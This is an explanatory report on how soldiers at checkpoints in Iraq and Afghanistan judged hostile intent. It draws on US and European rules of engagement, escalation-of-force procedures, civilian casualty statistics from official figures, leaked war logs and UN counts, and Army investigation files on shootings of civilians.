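# Judging hostile intent at military checkpoints, and whether AI could judge it better

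## What hostile intent means and how a checkpoint encounter unfolds

A military checkpoint is a place on a road where soldiers stop vehicles and people to search or identify them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents drove car bombs at checkpoints and convoys and wore explosives under ordinary clothes, so soldiers on guard had to judge quickly whether a stranger meant to attack. Armed forces call this intention to attack "hostile intent". Soldiers have often mistaken harmless people for attackers and shot them. Military researchers have tried to build sensors and software to help soldiers judge intent.

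In 2019, Philip Root was an Army lieutenant colonel and acting deputy director of a technology office at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, an interview that year about one such project, he described a van speeding towards a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds between seeing the van and the moment it could explode, and in that time it covers roughly 370 metres. Before it arrives, they have to decide whether it is full of explosives or full of children, which Root said look the same from the outside.

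The soldiers put up a stop sign, and if the driver goes past it, they send up a flare or fire warning shots. Root called the sign a probe because the soldiers learn something from the driver's response that they can't learn from looking at the van. Root said that driving past one sign, or even several, does not make him a target, but that "at some point" the soldiers conclude that he has failed too many tests. Root did not give a number, and the limit depends on the soldiers' orders and on what their country counts as a threat.

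### Firing on status and firing on conduct

Those orders are the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines them as official directives on when, where, how and against whom a military's members may use force. In the United States they start from one standing document, which each headquarters adapts to its own mission. Individual soldiers get them on a pocket-sized card. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine levels of command between the standing document and the soldier. The rules commonly require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target.

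Once the US authorities have declared an armed group hostile, American troops may attack its members on sight, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status".

A person's status can rest on a guess. A veteran writing in The Free Press recalled a 2004 briefing outside the Iraqi city of Fallujah, after the Iraqi government and the 1st Marine Division had spent weeks telling civilians to leave. A military lawyer explained that troops would presume any military-age man still in the city to be hostile and could kill him on sight. They did not have to watch what he did first, but the presumption was a guess based on his age, sex and location.

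Soldiers at a checkpoint usually can't identify a driver as an enemy, because the driver is a stranger and insurgents wear no uniform. They fire because of what the driver is doing or seems about to do. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compares how American, British, French and German forces handled such decisions in Afghanistan, drawing on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. Most of the soldiers said that nearly every time they had fired, it was in self-defence or at perceived hostile intent. One US military lawyer said his team took at least one or two calls a day from troops asking whether they could fire.

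International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, lets soldiers attack enemy fighters, but civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It contains no provision on a soldier's self-defence, so each country has addressed it in its own way, mostly through rules of engagement.

### The American wording

The American definitions come from the Standing Rules of Engagement of 13 June 2005. Much of that document is secret, but the definitions are public, and *Rules of Engagement* reproduces them.

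- A **hostile act** is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the US authorities have designated. It includes force that directly impedes the mission.
- **Hostile intent** is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and property, or the threat of force to impede the mission.
- Whether force is **imminent** depends on "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time". Then comes the sentence that critics have fastened on: "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

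US forces "at any level", including a private at the gate, may determine whether someone is showing hostile intent. Either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers the right of self-defence, which unit commanders also have an obligation to exercise. The force they use may exceed what the attacker has used or threatened, but not what a decisive response requires. Troops should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the rules do not make this a condition of firing.

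A hostile act is already happening, while hostile intent has to be inferred from what someone does beforehand. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. One American training example that Gaston reproduces treats a vehicle "purposefully speeding directly at you" as a hostile act. But the soldier sees only the speed and infers the purpose before any attack has happened, so this is a judgment of intent. Other training material classes a car that speeds at a checkpoint and ignores warning signs as hostile intent. A British soldier told Gaston that the distinctions were "murky".

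No public document shows that the 2005 rules have a successor. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that the Army's 2015 legal handbook described an update as due for publication in 2014, but that it had still not appeared. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the 2005 text in response to a freedom-of-information request, and that text includes a clause keeping its policies in effect until rescinded. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, has since attacked "stupid rules of engagement" twice, in a speech to generals and admirals in September 2025 and at a press briefing on 2 March 2026. Neither Just Security's coverage of the speech nor *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), written days after the briefing, mentions a new definition of hostile intent, and both treat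 the 2005 document as current. Commanders may well have loosened or tightened the orders for particular theatres, but most of those orders are secret.

### Too subjective and too broad

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which interviewed dozens of current and former military personnel and other experts, found two faults in the American rule. It is too subjective, because everything hangs on the word "imminent" and the standing rules explain that word only by what it need not mean. A soldier under pressure has to supply the rest. (Lawyers who dealt with these shootings afterwards told Gaston that they were harder to investigate too, partly because of deference to the soldier's own perception of the threat.)

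The clinic also complains that the definition is too broad. If "imminent" need not mean immediate, and nothing sets an outer limit, a threat can count even when it is quite far off. A senior German commander gave Gaston the example of a known bomb-maker building a bomb in a rural area, from which it could not reach any troops for several days. "Americans would consider that a lawful target; Germans would not," he said. The clinic says the 2005 rule is broader than both earlier American rules and NATO's. It asked the US military to narrow the definition and provide lasting guidance on how to apply it.

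Eric Montalvo, a US military lawyer whose work Gaston discusses, argues that the looser wording of 2005 followed directly from the Bush administration's 2002 national security strategy, which expanded the right the United States claimed to strike before an attack was under way. The link is plausible because the United States treats a soldier's right to self-defence as derived from the state's own right to defend itself.

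At a checkpoint, the criticism about evidence matters more than the one about timing. A car bomb 15 seconds away is imminent under any definition, including the strictest European one. A narrower time limit would protect the man digging by the road or talking on a phone, whom soldiers might otherwise shoot for what could happen later. It would do much less for the family in the van, because soldiers there are unsure whether an attack is coming at all, and only better guidance on what counts as evidence would help with that.

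Many soldiers think the danger comes from rules that are too narrow. One British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules bring "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another, who had fought in a period of tighter limits, said that they made troops fight with "one hand tied behind their backs". Some evidence supports this complaint. Several armies forbade their soldiers to shoot an unarmed person, and interviewees said that Taliban fighters had learned this and would shoot, then drop their weapons. French troops said they could not have fired at such a man even minutes later, but American troops saw no problem with doing so.

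Narrow rules can also leave civilians without protection. A human rights investigator who had worked in the Central African Republic described armed gangs who knew how little French soldiers were allowed to do, and who threw pieces of their victims' flesh at them. In Kosovo, French troops faced a violent and partly armed mob but could not respond in self-defence because they could not identify an individual attacker. These cases are a good argument against rules that let troops act only after a direct attack by an identified person. They support the American wording less strongly, since a rule could let troops act against a mob or a gang without stretching "imminent" over several days.

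### The shepherd with the phone

A French commander who served in eastern Afghanistan gave Gaston a case that shows the differences between the four armies more clearly than the van does. Convoys are leaving a base while a shepherd nearby talks on his phone. The commander thought the shepherd was clearly telling someone where the convoys were. He counted this as a hostile act, but asked, "can you just kill the guy?" He said he would not have given the order, though many of the international forces in Afghanistan would have fired.

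| | Source of a soldier's right of self-defence | Authority to fire on hostile intent | The man with the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The state's own right of self-defence | Part of self-defence, so always available | May fire if other signs point to an imminent attack |
| United Kingdom | Domestic criminal law | Separate permission; a standing one in Afghanistan from May 2009 | Some troops who served before 2007 could fire; others generally could not |
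| France | Domestic criminal law | Separate permission, in practice a commander's order each time | No, unless a commander specifically authorises it |
| Germany | Domestic criminal law | Separate permission, unavailable until mid-2009 | No, without specific information that he is calling in an attack |

For the three European armies, self-defence means responding to an attack that is under way or imminent. Using force against a less direct threat requires further permission, under rules that name hostile acts and hostile intent as grounds for force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, states introduced those rules to bridge the gap between the broad American idea of self-defence and their own narrower one. Commanders and governments can withhold this permission, but they cannot normally take away the right to self-defence. European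 guidance listed a speeding vehicle that ignores warning signs as a hostile act that does not trigger self-defence. A British or German soldier might therefore need permission to stop Root's van, while an American would rely on the right to self-defence.

American soldiers told Gaston that they looked for more than a phone before shooting, such as binoculars, a military radio, or talk that rose and fell with the gunfire. "You can't just shoot at everyone with a cell phone," one of their lawyers said, because the man might just have bad reception. US units also more often had intercepted calls and an interpreter listening in, so some of their readiness to fire came from better information rather than looser law. They could still decide to fire on observation alone.

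French practice was the most restrained of the four, and law explains only part of it. Before 2005, a French soldier who fired on hostile intent, even under orders, risked prosecution at home for assault or murder. A change to the Defence Code that year removed the risk for acts within the rules of engagement and international law, but French soldiers went on behaving much as before. Most said they would not fire first, and commanders expected them to request permission, reasoning that with hostile intent there is "time to reflect, analyze, and ask for permission". A soldier may have that time when watching a shepherd, but hardly when a van is approaching. French forces kept these habits even after an ambush killed ten of their soldiers in 2008. As far as Gaston could tell, they responded by patrolling less often or with more air cover.

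Germany offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because its rules changed. Until mid-2009 the German government did not regard its troops as taking part in an armed conflict, and soldiers understood that they could shoot only when someone shot at them. New rules that summer let them act on hostile intent. A commander who served before and after the change said that afterwards "you could also base it on the intent of the man". Even then, another German commander taught his junior soldiers to consider other explanations for what they saw, since a man on a phone could be a spotter or could be calling his mother.

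This evidence comes from interviews in which people described their own armies and each other's, often years later and partly in answer to hypothetical cases. American troops also tended to serve longer tours in more violent areas, and several interviewees attributed the heavier use of force to that strain. But a United Nations adviser who had worked alongside US troops said they escalated only after something "pretty explicit", such as aiming or waving a weapon. The legal differences between the four countries are well documented, but it is harder to tell from interviews how far they changed what soldiers did, as opposed to what soldiers believed they could do.

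### The steps before lethal fire

To avoid choosing at once between doing nothing and killing the driver, armies use a procedure called escalation of force, or EOF: a sequence of warnings and increasing force meant to stop a possible threat before anyone shoots to kill. The US military also uses the term as a label for the incidents in which troops go through it. Details differ between units and periods, but for a vehicle the usual order runs roughly like this:

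1. Signs, cones or barriers tell drivers to slow down and stop.
2. Soldiers wave, shout, or use a horn or loudspeaker.
3. They shine a light or laser, or send up a flare.
4. They raise their weapons so that the driver can see them.
5. They fire warning shots away from the vehicle.
6. They shoot at the tyres or engine to disable it.
7. They shoot at the driver.

The steps give a harmless driver the chance to stop and give soldiers evidence to judge him by, though that evidence may be poor. The standing rules call for de-escalation only if time and circumstances permit, so a soldier who believes an attack is seconds away may go straight to the last step.

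If soldiers spread the first six steps evenly over Root's 15 seconds, the driver would have two and a half seconds, or about 60 metres of road, to notice each one, understand it and obey. A checkpoint with a longer view, or with obstacles that force cars to slow down early, gives everyone more time. There may be less time around a convoy, because the soldiers are moving too and cannot set up signs along the road ahead.

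### The two possible errors

In a false alarm, soldiers judge a harmless person or vehicle to be a threat. In a miss, they judge a real attacker to be harmless. At a checkpoint, a false alarm can kill the people in the car, and a miss can kill the soldiers and anyone standing near them.

A false alarm can happen without anyone breaking the rules. A US commander who had worked at NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan told Gaston of cases in which a soldier fired on a speeding car and then learned that it was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. "Afghans did nothing wrong, the soldier followed ROEs," the commander said. This is possible because the American definition refers to the facts known to the soldiers at the time, and the soldier did not know who was in the car.

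How often such things happen depends on how good the soldiers' judgment is and on the base rate, the share of approaching people or vehicles that are attackers. A guard who watches hundreds of cars pass in a day may never meet a bomber, but still has to decide whether a car that does not slow down is attacking.

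## What the incident statistics from Iraq and Afghanistan show

The published statistics cover only EOF incidents, in which soldiers had already begun the sequence of warnings. They leave out the cars that passed through a checkpoint without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate the base rate. In Iraq, US officers at first told reporters that they kept no figures on EOF incidents. In June 2006 a military spokeswoman told Alastair Macdonald of Reuters that commanders had been tracking them since July 2005, more than two years after the invasion.

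### The command's own figures in Iraq

The US-led command in Iraq gave Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for American troops, an early count covering eight weeks at the start of 2006. Incidents averaged about ten a day across the country. About 5% killed an Iraqi civilian and 11% injured one, which the newspaper calculated as more than 30 deaths and more than 60 injuries. More than 70% happened in the daytime, so darkness can't explain most of them, though there was presumably more traffic by day.

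The total includes incidents in which soldiers never fired, such as those in which a driver stopped when a soldier waved at him. The risk of death once soldiers had opened fire must therefore have been higher than 5%.

A senior military intelligence source told Macdonald that there were about 4,000 incidents in 2005 and that less than 2% of them involved an actual threat. Macdonald could not confirm either number. The first is believable, since 4,000 a year is about 11 a day, close to the rate the command logged a few months later. If the second is right, fewer than 80 incidents that year involved a real threat.

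Some of the drivers were attackers. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second-ranking US commander in Iraq, told Stars and Stripes about a gunner near Fallujah who had fired the week before on a vehicle full of explosives, which "blew sky high". One real bomb in a week of about 70 incidents would fit the source's 2%, but this is one general's anecdote about a single week.

### The leaked war logs

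In October 2010 the website WikiLeaks published nearly 400,000 reports by US soldiers of "significant actions" in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Iraq war logs* (2010) describes the database, which the Bureau and a handful of news organisations saw before publication. The military had not previously released the number of civilians its troops had killed in escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WikiLeaks documents give Iraqis a fuller picture of war* (2010).

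The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints*, based on a hand count by its journalists, reports 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys, in which 681 civilians and 120 insurgents died. Including Iraqi soldiers and police, 832 people died. Channel 4 News' *Iraq war files* (2010), based on the same work, reports 834 dead, 2,218 wounded civilians and 13 dead coalition troops.

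Between five and six civilians died for every insurgent killed. The rate was 4.9 civilian deaths per 100 incidents, very close to what the command found in its eight weeks in 2006, although both figures are based on reports by the soldiers involved. At least 30 of the dead were children.

Al Jazeera also had early access to the logs, and IslamWeb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths* (2010) reprints its analysis. Al Jazeera found that soldiers had reported more than 300 civilians injured by ricochets from warning shots. It noted that no one can tell from a log whether a bullet ricocheted or the soldier aimed badly and wrote "ricochet" afterwards.

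The logs record more civilian casualties than at least one official total. In July 2007 Nancy Youssef of McClatchy Newspapers obtained figures from a briefing for General David Petraeus, the coalition commander. *US shot or killed 429 Iraqi civilians in the last year* (2007) quotes her report that troops had killed or wounded 429 civilians in the year since July 2006, in 3,200 incidents in which they fired warning shots. Al Jazeera counted 567 killed or wounded in the logs for that year, 32% more.

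Part of the gap may come from definitions, because a count limited to incidents with warning shots would leave out cases in which soldiers fired straight at a car. Clerical error could explain more of it. *Iraq War Logs* (2010), by Iraq Body Count, a group that collates reports of deaths in the war, found many logs that had a zero in the casualty column but described deaths in the text. Official announcements seemed to rely on adding up the columns, so the journalists, who read the text, would find more deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's numbers don't add up, U.S. says* reported that in 2007 aides to American commanders conceded that the military had probably been undercounting civilian casualties.

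For 2005, however, the military's figure is higher than the count from the logs, though both are incomplete. The military told Reuters that its troops had shot dead about 350 Iraqis in EOF incidents that year, while the Bureau found nearly 300 civilian deaths in the logs.

The logs are weakest for the early years. Two months are missing, and the logs contain almost no civilian deaths from the two American assaults on Fallujah in 2004, though Iraq Body Count has evidence of at least 1,226. The Bureau found only 22 civilian deaths in EOF incidents in all of 2004 and concluded that the killing grew worse in 2005. Better reporting probably explains at least part of the increase. The command's spokeswoman told Stars and Stripes that incidents may have been more frequent before the eight-week count, though she did not trust the earlier statistics.

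### Who decided what the dead had been

The unit that fired usually wrote the report and decided whether to record the dead as civilians or enemies. Al Jazeera found that units rarely updated a report with what they later learned about the people they had shot. In July 2007, soldiers in Baghdad fired on a BMW, which burst into flames, and they reported ammunition going off inside. The dead were apparently a man, a woman and two children. Nobody tried to find out who they were or why the car contained ammunition, and the unit closed the file.

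Some incident reports were wrong. After soldiers in Tal Afar shot a couple in their car in January 2005, the log recorded all six children in the back seat as unharmed, but Channel 4 News established that a bullet had paralysed one of them, an 11-year-old boy. In Haditha, American troops shot 24 civilians in November 2005, but the log attributes 15 civilian deaths to a bomb attack, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Five bombshells from WikiLeaks Iraq war documents*.

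Iraq Body Count tried to measure part of this problem by comparing a sample of the deaths that soldiers had classed as enemy with press reports and other public sources. It found disagreement over about 14% of them. The sample covered every kind of fighting, but if the same share held for escalation-of-force (EOF) incidents, the status of about 17 of the 120 dead recorded as insurgents would be in dispute, which would not change the overall picture much.

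Follow-up was limited partly because there were so many cases. An officer attached to a Marine unit that investigated escalation-of-force incidents in 2004 and 2005 said that investigating every civilian casualty would have taken all the unit's time, "because it just happens a lot". The World Socialist Web Site's *US forces kill Iraqi civilians every day* (2007) took the remark from interviews with veterans in The Nation. The site is partisan, but the officer had no obvious reason to make his own unit's work look incomplete.

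### The fall in deaths in 2006

In June 2006 the military announced a large improvement. The table sets its figures for civilians killed per week beside those from the logs.

| Period | Military briefing | Leaked logs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7 | Between 5 and 6 |
| January 2006 | 4 | |
| Five months before the announcement | | 3.5 |
| June 2006 | 1 | |
| May 2006 to end of 2009 | | 1.7 |

Fellow officers gave much of the credit to Chiarelli. After taking up his post in January 2006, he pressed for tighter procedures, and in April he ordered senior commanders to investigate every EOF incident with serious casualties. The Carnegie Council's *The Real Surge of 2007* cites his campaign as an example of how the United States can reduce such deaths if it wants to.

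The dates only partly fit, because deaths had already fallen from seven a week to four by January, which was half of the total fall. American forces had stepped up their efforts in mid-2005, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned office. That earlier push may explain the first half of the fall, but no published weekly series shows when deaths began to drop.

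Al Jazeera disputed the military's figure of one death a week. It found 73 civilian deaths in the logs for the five months before the announcement, or 3.5 a week, and called this more than three times the military's claim. The comparison is a little unfair, since the military was describing June and Al Jazeera averaged five months. Still, an average of 3.5 leaves little room for a steady decline from four to one. If the rate did fall to one a week, it did so late in the period, and the military's figure reflected only a few weeks with fewer deaths.

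The best evidence for the new procedures comes from one of those weeks, 11 to 17 June, when there were about 50 incidents and one injury nationwide. Earlier in the year there had been about 70 incidents and three or four deaths a week. Incidents had fallen by less than a third while the harm had almost disappeared, as one would expect if soldiers were still stopping suspicious cars but shooting less readily.

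The decline did not last. The number of people killed or wounded was 22 in July 2006, 26 in August and 41 in September, when American troops were moving into some of the most violent parts of Baghdad. In February 2007, as the United States sent more troops to Iraq, it was 46, even though Chiarelli's orders were only months old. Casualties evidently depended a great deal on where the troops were and how many drivers they met.

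Over the longer run deaths did stay well below the level of 2005, but by then other things had changed. The logs contain more than 3,500 incidents for 2007 and fewer than 1,600 for 2008. Al Jazeera put this down partly to new rules and partly to Iraqi forces, who had taken over many checkpoints and whose shootings the Americans seldom reported. To separate the two, someone would have to compare units that adopted the procedures early with similar units that adopted them late, or at least divide the deaths by the number of American checkpoints and convoys. No published figures allow either, so the procedures may have saved many lives, but the fall of 2006 is weak evidence that they did. (What the measures were, and how drivers responded to them, is a separate matter from the totals.)

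### Afghanistan

The Joint Staff study found that reliable figures for civilian casualties in Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. Military officials in Kabul gave some of these figures to the New York Times in March 2010. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reported that American and NATO troops had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in 95 shootings from convoys and checkpoints since the previous summer. None of the victims had proved to be a danger to the troops.

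Their commander, General Stanley McChrystal, had told soldiers the same in a video conference. "We've shot an amazing number of people," he said, and to his knowledge "none has proven to have been a real threat". The fuller transcript in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* shows that he meant the incidents during his nine months in command in which troops had hurt someone. He said that none of the vehicles in those incidents had held a suicide bomb or weapons, and that many had held families.

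McChrystal's remark is good evidence about bombs, because soldiers can search a car after shooting at it. It is weaker evidence about whether a driver was, for instance, scouting for the Taliban, since a search would reveal little about that. He also said nothing about people whom soldiers warned off without hurting. And soldiers who stopped a real bomber may have reported an enemy attack instead of an EOF incident, which would have kept him out of the figures. This can't have happened every time in Iraq, because the logs there list dead insurgents under EOF.

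The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, kept a separate count. It covered shootings by Afghan as well as international forces. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic collected the annual numbers of civilian deaths in such incidents:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 36 | 45 | 38 | 14 | 31 |

UNAMA's staff visited the scene where they could, interviewed witnesses and checked their accounts against other sources, which is more independent than relying on the unit that fired. UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report 2012* (2013) says that they left out any victim whose civilian status remained uncertain, and that they probably undercounted. But UNAMA defined an EOF incident as one in which civilians fail to notice, understand or follow soldiers' warnings, so a suicide bomber whom soldiers shot in time would not be counted. The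 UN figures therefore count false alarms and cannot be used to work out how often soldiers identified a real threat correctly.

The trend is hard to interpret. McChrystal took command in mid-2009 and issued directives to protect civilians. Deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third that year, but Oppel found no sign of a fall in convoy and checkpoint shootings, and the UN figure for 2010 was the highest of the six. When the UN figure dropped to 14 deaths in 2012, UNAMA took this as a sign that troops were trying harder to tell civilians from real threats, but the figure more than doubled the next year.

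UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* for 2013 breaks that increase down by force. Deaths caused by international troops rose from 3 to 17, and those caused by Afghan forces from 9 to 13. UNAMA suggested that the closure of hundreds of international bases had put more convoys on the roads, where soldiers feared attack. That is plausible, and similar changes could have affected the figures for earlier years, since nobody adjusted them for how many troops were in the country or how much they drove. The numbers are also small. Incidents that hurt civilians rose only from 35 to 41, so a few shootings at full cars could account for much of the increase in deaths.

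### Whether restraint put troops at risk

The Joint Staff study is the most cited evidence against the belief, held by many soldiers, that sparing civilians gets more soldiers killed. Its author, Larry Lewis, an analyst who had spent four years on the subject, called the measures to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan a "win-win". The data suggested "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties".

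Lewis's paper is a short summary of earlier studies, and it gives neither the data nor the method behind that sentence. "No apparent cost" means that the analysts looked for a rise in troop casualties and found none. Troop casualties in those years also depended on other factors, including roadside bombs, the arrival of reinforcements and, from mid-2012, Afghan forces leading most operations. The analysts could easily have missed a modest extra risk to gunners at checkpoints.

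The finding also covers civilian casualties of every kind, and the clearest early progress was in air strikes. Unlike a pilot, who gives up an attack when he holds off bombing a house, a gunner who holds off shooting at a car may die if he is wrong. McChrystal assured his troops that his rules had not affected self-defence: "Nothing has changed to limit your right or responsibility to defend yourself." If so, the war in Afghanistan never tested what happens to soldiers when commanders raise the bar for firing in self-defence. The study is evidence against the general claim that protecting civilians must lead to more soldiers' deaths, but it provides little evidence about cases like the van at the checkpoint.

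Commanders had reason to expect that restraint would make troops safer. Chiarelli said that every such shooting created "more people that shoot at us". Command Sergeant Major Michael Hall, the senior enlisted man in the NATO force, said that many detainees at the American prison at Bagram had joined the insurgency after troops shot people they knew. Both men were well placed to hear such stories, but neither gave a number. The gunner who holds fire also takes the extra risk immediately, while any benefit goes to troops patrolling the area months later.

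### Deaths and attackers outside the figures

Private security contractors shot drivers in both countries, and the military statistics omit those deaths. They also omit civilians whom troops killed in raids or in battle. That is reasonable in a count of escalation-of-force incidents, but it means the totals understate how often soldiers misread people.

The larger gaps concern the attackers. The counts leave out bombers who saw a well-guarded checkpoint and turned back, so we cannot tell from them whether warnings and shootings deterred many attackers or hardly any. No one published the number of vehicles that passed either, so calculating the chance that a particular alarm is real requires assuming what share of vehicles carried attackers.

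EOF reports also include almost no misses, cases in which soldiers mistook an attacker for an ordinary driver. If such an attacker blew himself up beside them, the report would normally describe a bomb attack, because the soldiers had never begun to escalate. The count of 13 coalition troops who died in EOF incidents in Iraq therefore does not measure how many died because someone held fire. To find that number, an investigator would have to examine each suicide attack and establish what the guards saw before the explosion and how they interpreted it.

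## What investigation files show about how soldiers misread people

After a serious shooting, a US Army commander can appoint an officer to establish what happened. The officer takes sworn statements from the soldiers, judges whether they followed the rules of engagement, and recommends changes. Soldiers call this a 15-6 investigation, after the number of the regulation governing it. The American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil-rights group, obtained a large batch of these files through a freedom-of-information request and summarised them case by case in *Army 15-6 Documents* (2007). Unlike the casualty totals, the files contain the soldiers' own accounts of what they saw and why they fired.

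### What soldiers took for a threat

The political scientist Thomas Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*, reviewed 154 declassified reports from this archive. Many of the people in them had done very little. One man was "wandering aimlessly" in the road holding a raw potato, which soldiers mistook for a grenade. Soldiers pursued and shot another man after he made a "suspicious U-turn" on his way to a checkpoint. Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, adds the examples of swerving into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact, walking erratically and becoming agitated when stopped.

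Soldiers could see a threat even in a stationary vehicle. At 1.45 one morning in 2005, a patrol near Kalsu saw a dump truck parked beside the road. Car bombs had recently killed two soldiers, and troops had new orders to err on the side of their own safety. The soldiers stayed 200 metres back, shone a spotlight at the truck, and fired at its tyres, to its left and into its engine. Then they heard screaming. The driver, 22-year-old Ali Salem Gaber, died of wounds to his legs. Gregory mentions a rubbish-truck driver, probably the same man, whom soldiers killed after he fell asleep in his cab.

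Investigators concluded that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 of the 154 cases (77%) and violated them in five. The finding was missing or blacked out in another 16, and the remaining 14 fall into none of these groups.

A finding of compliance meant only that the soldier's belief had been reasonable, and some investigators applied that standard generously. In November 2005, a driver in Taji swerved and slowed to between 5 and 10 mph after a warning shot, then began to speed up, and soldiers killed him. The investigating officer found no fault because the driver had not "CLEARLY" removed the impression of hostile intent. The files would be poor training data for software meant to recognise hostile intent unless someone first replaced the verdicts with a record of who the dead really were.

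### How much feelings explain

Gregory argues that the wording of the rules only partly explains why soldiers misread people. He thinks critics who blame vague rules, such as the Harvard clinic, assume that soldiers reason their way to a decision. In their statements, soldiers described bad feelings, gut instinct and a tense atmosphere, even though investigators had asked only for facts. Gregory argues that these feelings mattered as much as conscious judgment, and that assumptions about gender and race shaped them before anyone came into view. According to Peace Science Digest, a person only had to be a "military-age male" to make soldiers uneasy, especially where attackers had struck before.

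Soldiers volunteered these remarks, which supports his argument. But they made them after someone had died, to an officer who would decide whether they had broken the rules. Under the American rules, whether a shooting was justified depends on what the soldier knew at the time, so a soldier who describes his fear is also defending himself. He may be sincere and still be explaining the shot by a feeling he noticed only afterwards.

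Soldiers' statements about what they were thinking are probably unreliable, since their accounts conflict even on simpler matters. After a shooting near a polling site in October 2005, soldiers disagreed about whether the laser they had pointed at the driver was red or green. The next day, at a bomb site in Baghdad, some soldiers remembered a man walking up to them alone and others remembered three men.

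The sample also leaves out men who made soldiers nervous but were allowed to pass, because nobody opens a file on them. To show that soldiers' unease, or the weight they gave to a man's age, led to shootings, Gregory would need to know how often the same factors were present when soldiers held fire.

The claim about race is the hardest to test with these files, because nearly everyone the soldiers met was Iraqi. In many of the car shootings, they couldn't see who was inside. In March 2005, soldiers at a base near Yusifiyah fired on a green car that had driven past warning signs, warning shots and disabling shots. They noticed only afterwards that it held nine people, five of them children. The soldiers can't have been reacting to the driver's face, though they may well have assumed that any Iraqi car could be a bomb. Prejudice about appearance can affect the decision more when the person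 is on foot and in plain view. Experiments that change only a person's appearance are a better way to measure it.

The files do support the more limited claim that soldiers felt uneasy, thought unease was a proper ground for firing, and usually found that investigators agreed. It is hard to contrast feelings with rules when the rules allow soldiers to act on what they perceive. Peace Science Digest concludes from the study that tightening the rules can't reduce the deaths, but says in the next paragraph that it probably would.

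### Why harmless drivers kept coming

Investigators seldom questioned the people in the cars, though they could have learned more from them. The ACLU notes in many files that nobody took statements from Iraqi witnesses, even in some cases where a passenger survived. When an explanation did emerge, it was usually simple.

Some drivers never saw the signal. On 12 May 2006, Marines blocked a road and traffic backed up for 800 metres. A grey Audi drove past the queue at about 60 mph. When it was 300 metres away, the Marines waved red flags and fired a flare. They then fired a tracer round, shots at the wheels and the grille, and finally 14 rounds from a heavy machine gun. At that speed, the car took about eight seconds to get from the flags to the last shots. The driver's wife, who was unhurt, said that they were coming home from their son's funeral and that her husband had very poor eyesight.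 The Marines had good reason to be alarmed by a car speeding past stopped traffic, but all their early warnings required the driver to see them.

Drivers could not always hear shouted warnings. In January 2006, soldiers shouted at a van from 200 metres away, without a loudspeaker and with their interpreter at another junction. They killed the two men in it. The investigating officer concluded that the driver could not have heard the shouting.

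Other drivers had no visible warning of a checkpoint. One night in August 2003, Adil al-Kawwaz was driving home in Baghdad with his wife and four children when he came too close to one. No signs or lights were visible, according to *Iraqi Civilians Fall Victim to Hair Triggers*, a Los Angeles Times article by a Human Rights Watch investigator. Soldiers killed him and three of the children. The Army found that the soldiers had followed the rules, while Human Rights Watch found that they had fired no warning shots.

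Signals that drivers did see could mislead them. In April 2006 soldiers near Mahmudiyah waved a light at a white van to make it stop. It kept coming, and they fired about 40 shots, killing a man. One of their commanders said that a driver could take a waved light at night to mean "come on around". According to one of the two files on the shooting, the van had already stopped and began to move only after a soldier shone a light at it. If so, the driver may have thought he was obeying. A few weeks later, another driver ignored American hand signals, possibly because Iraqi soldiers standing just out of the Americans' sight were waving him through.

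Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds*, its 2003 report on civilian deaths in Baghdad, describes the same confusion in the first months of the occupation. Checkpoints moved constantly, interpreters were scarce, and soldiers understood Iraqi hand gestures poorly. Soldiers sometimes shouted contradictory orders in English, telling people both to stay in the car and to get out.

Gunfire made some drivers try to get away. On 22 May 2006 a taxi drove towards a cordon that soldiers had marked with only a few traffic cones. A soldier shouted in Arabic and fired a warning shot, and the taxi slowed but kept coming. When soldiers shot at its tyres, the driver turned round and drove off. The soldiers kept firing through the rear window, hitting a woman passenger in the back and killing her.

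This was one of the few cases in which an investigator found a clear violation. But he opposed punishing the soldiers because he thought the escalation-of-force procedure had taught them that they could fire when in doubt, and he suggested abolishing the procedure. His superiors disagreed. They ordered a reprimand for one soldier and recommended punishment under military law.

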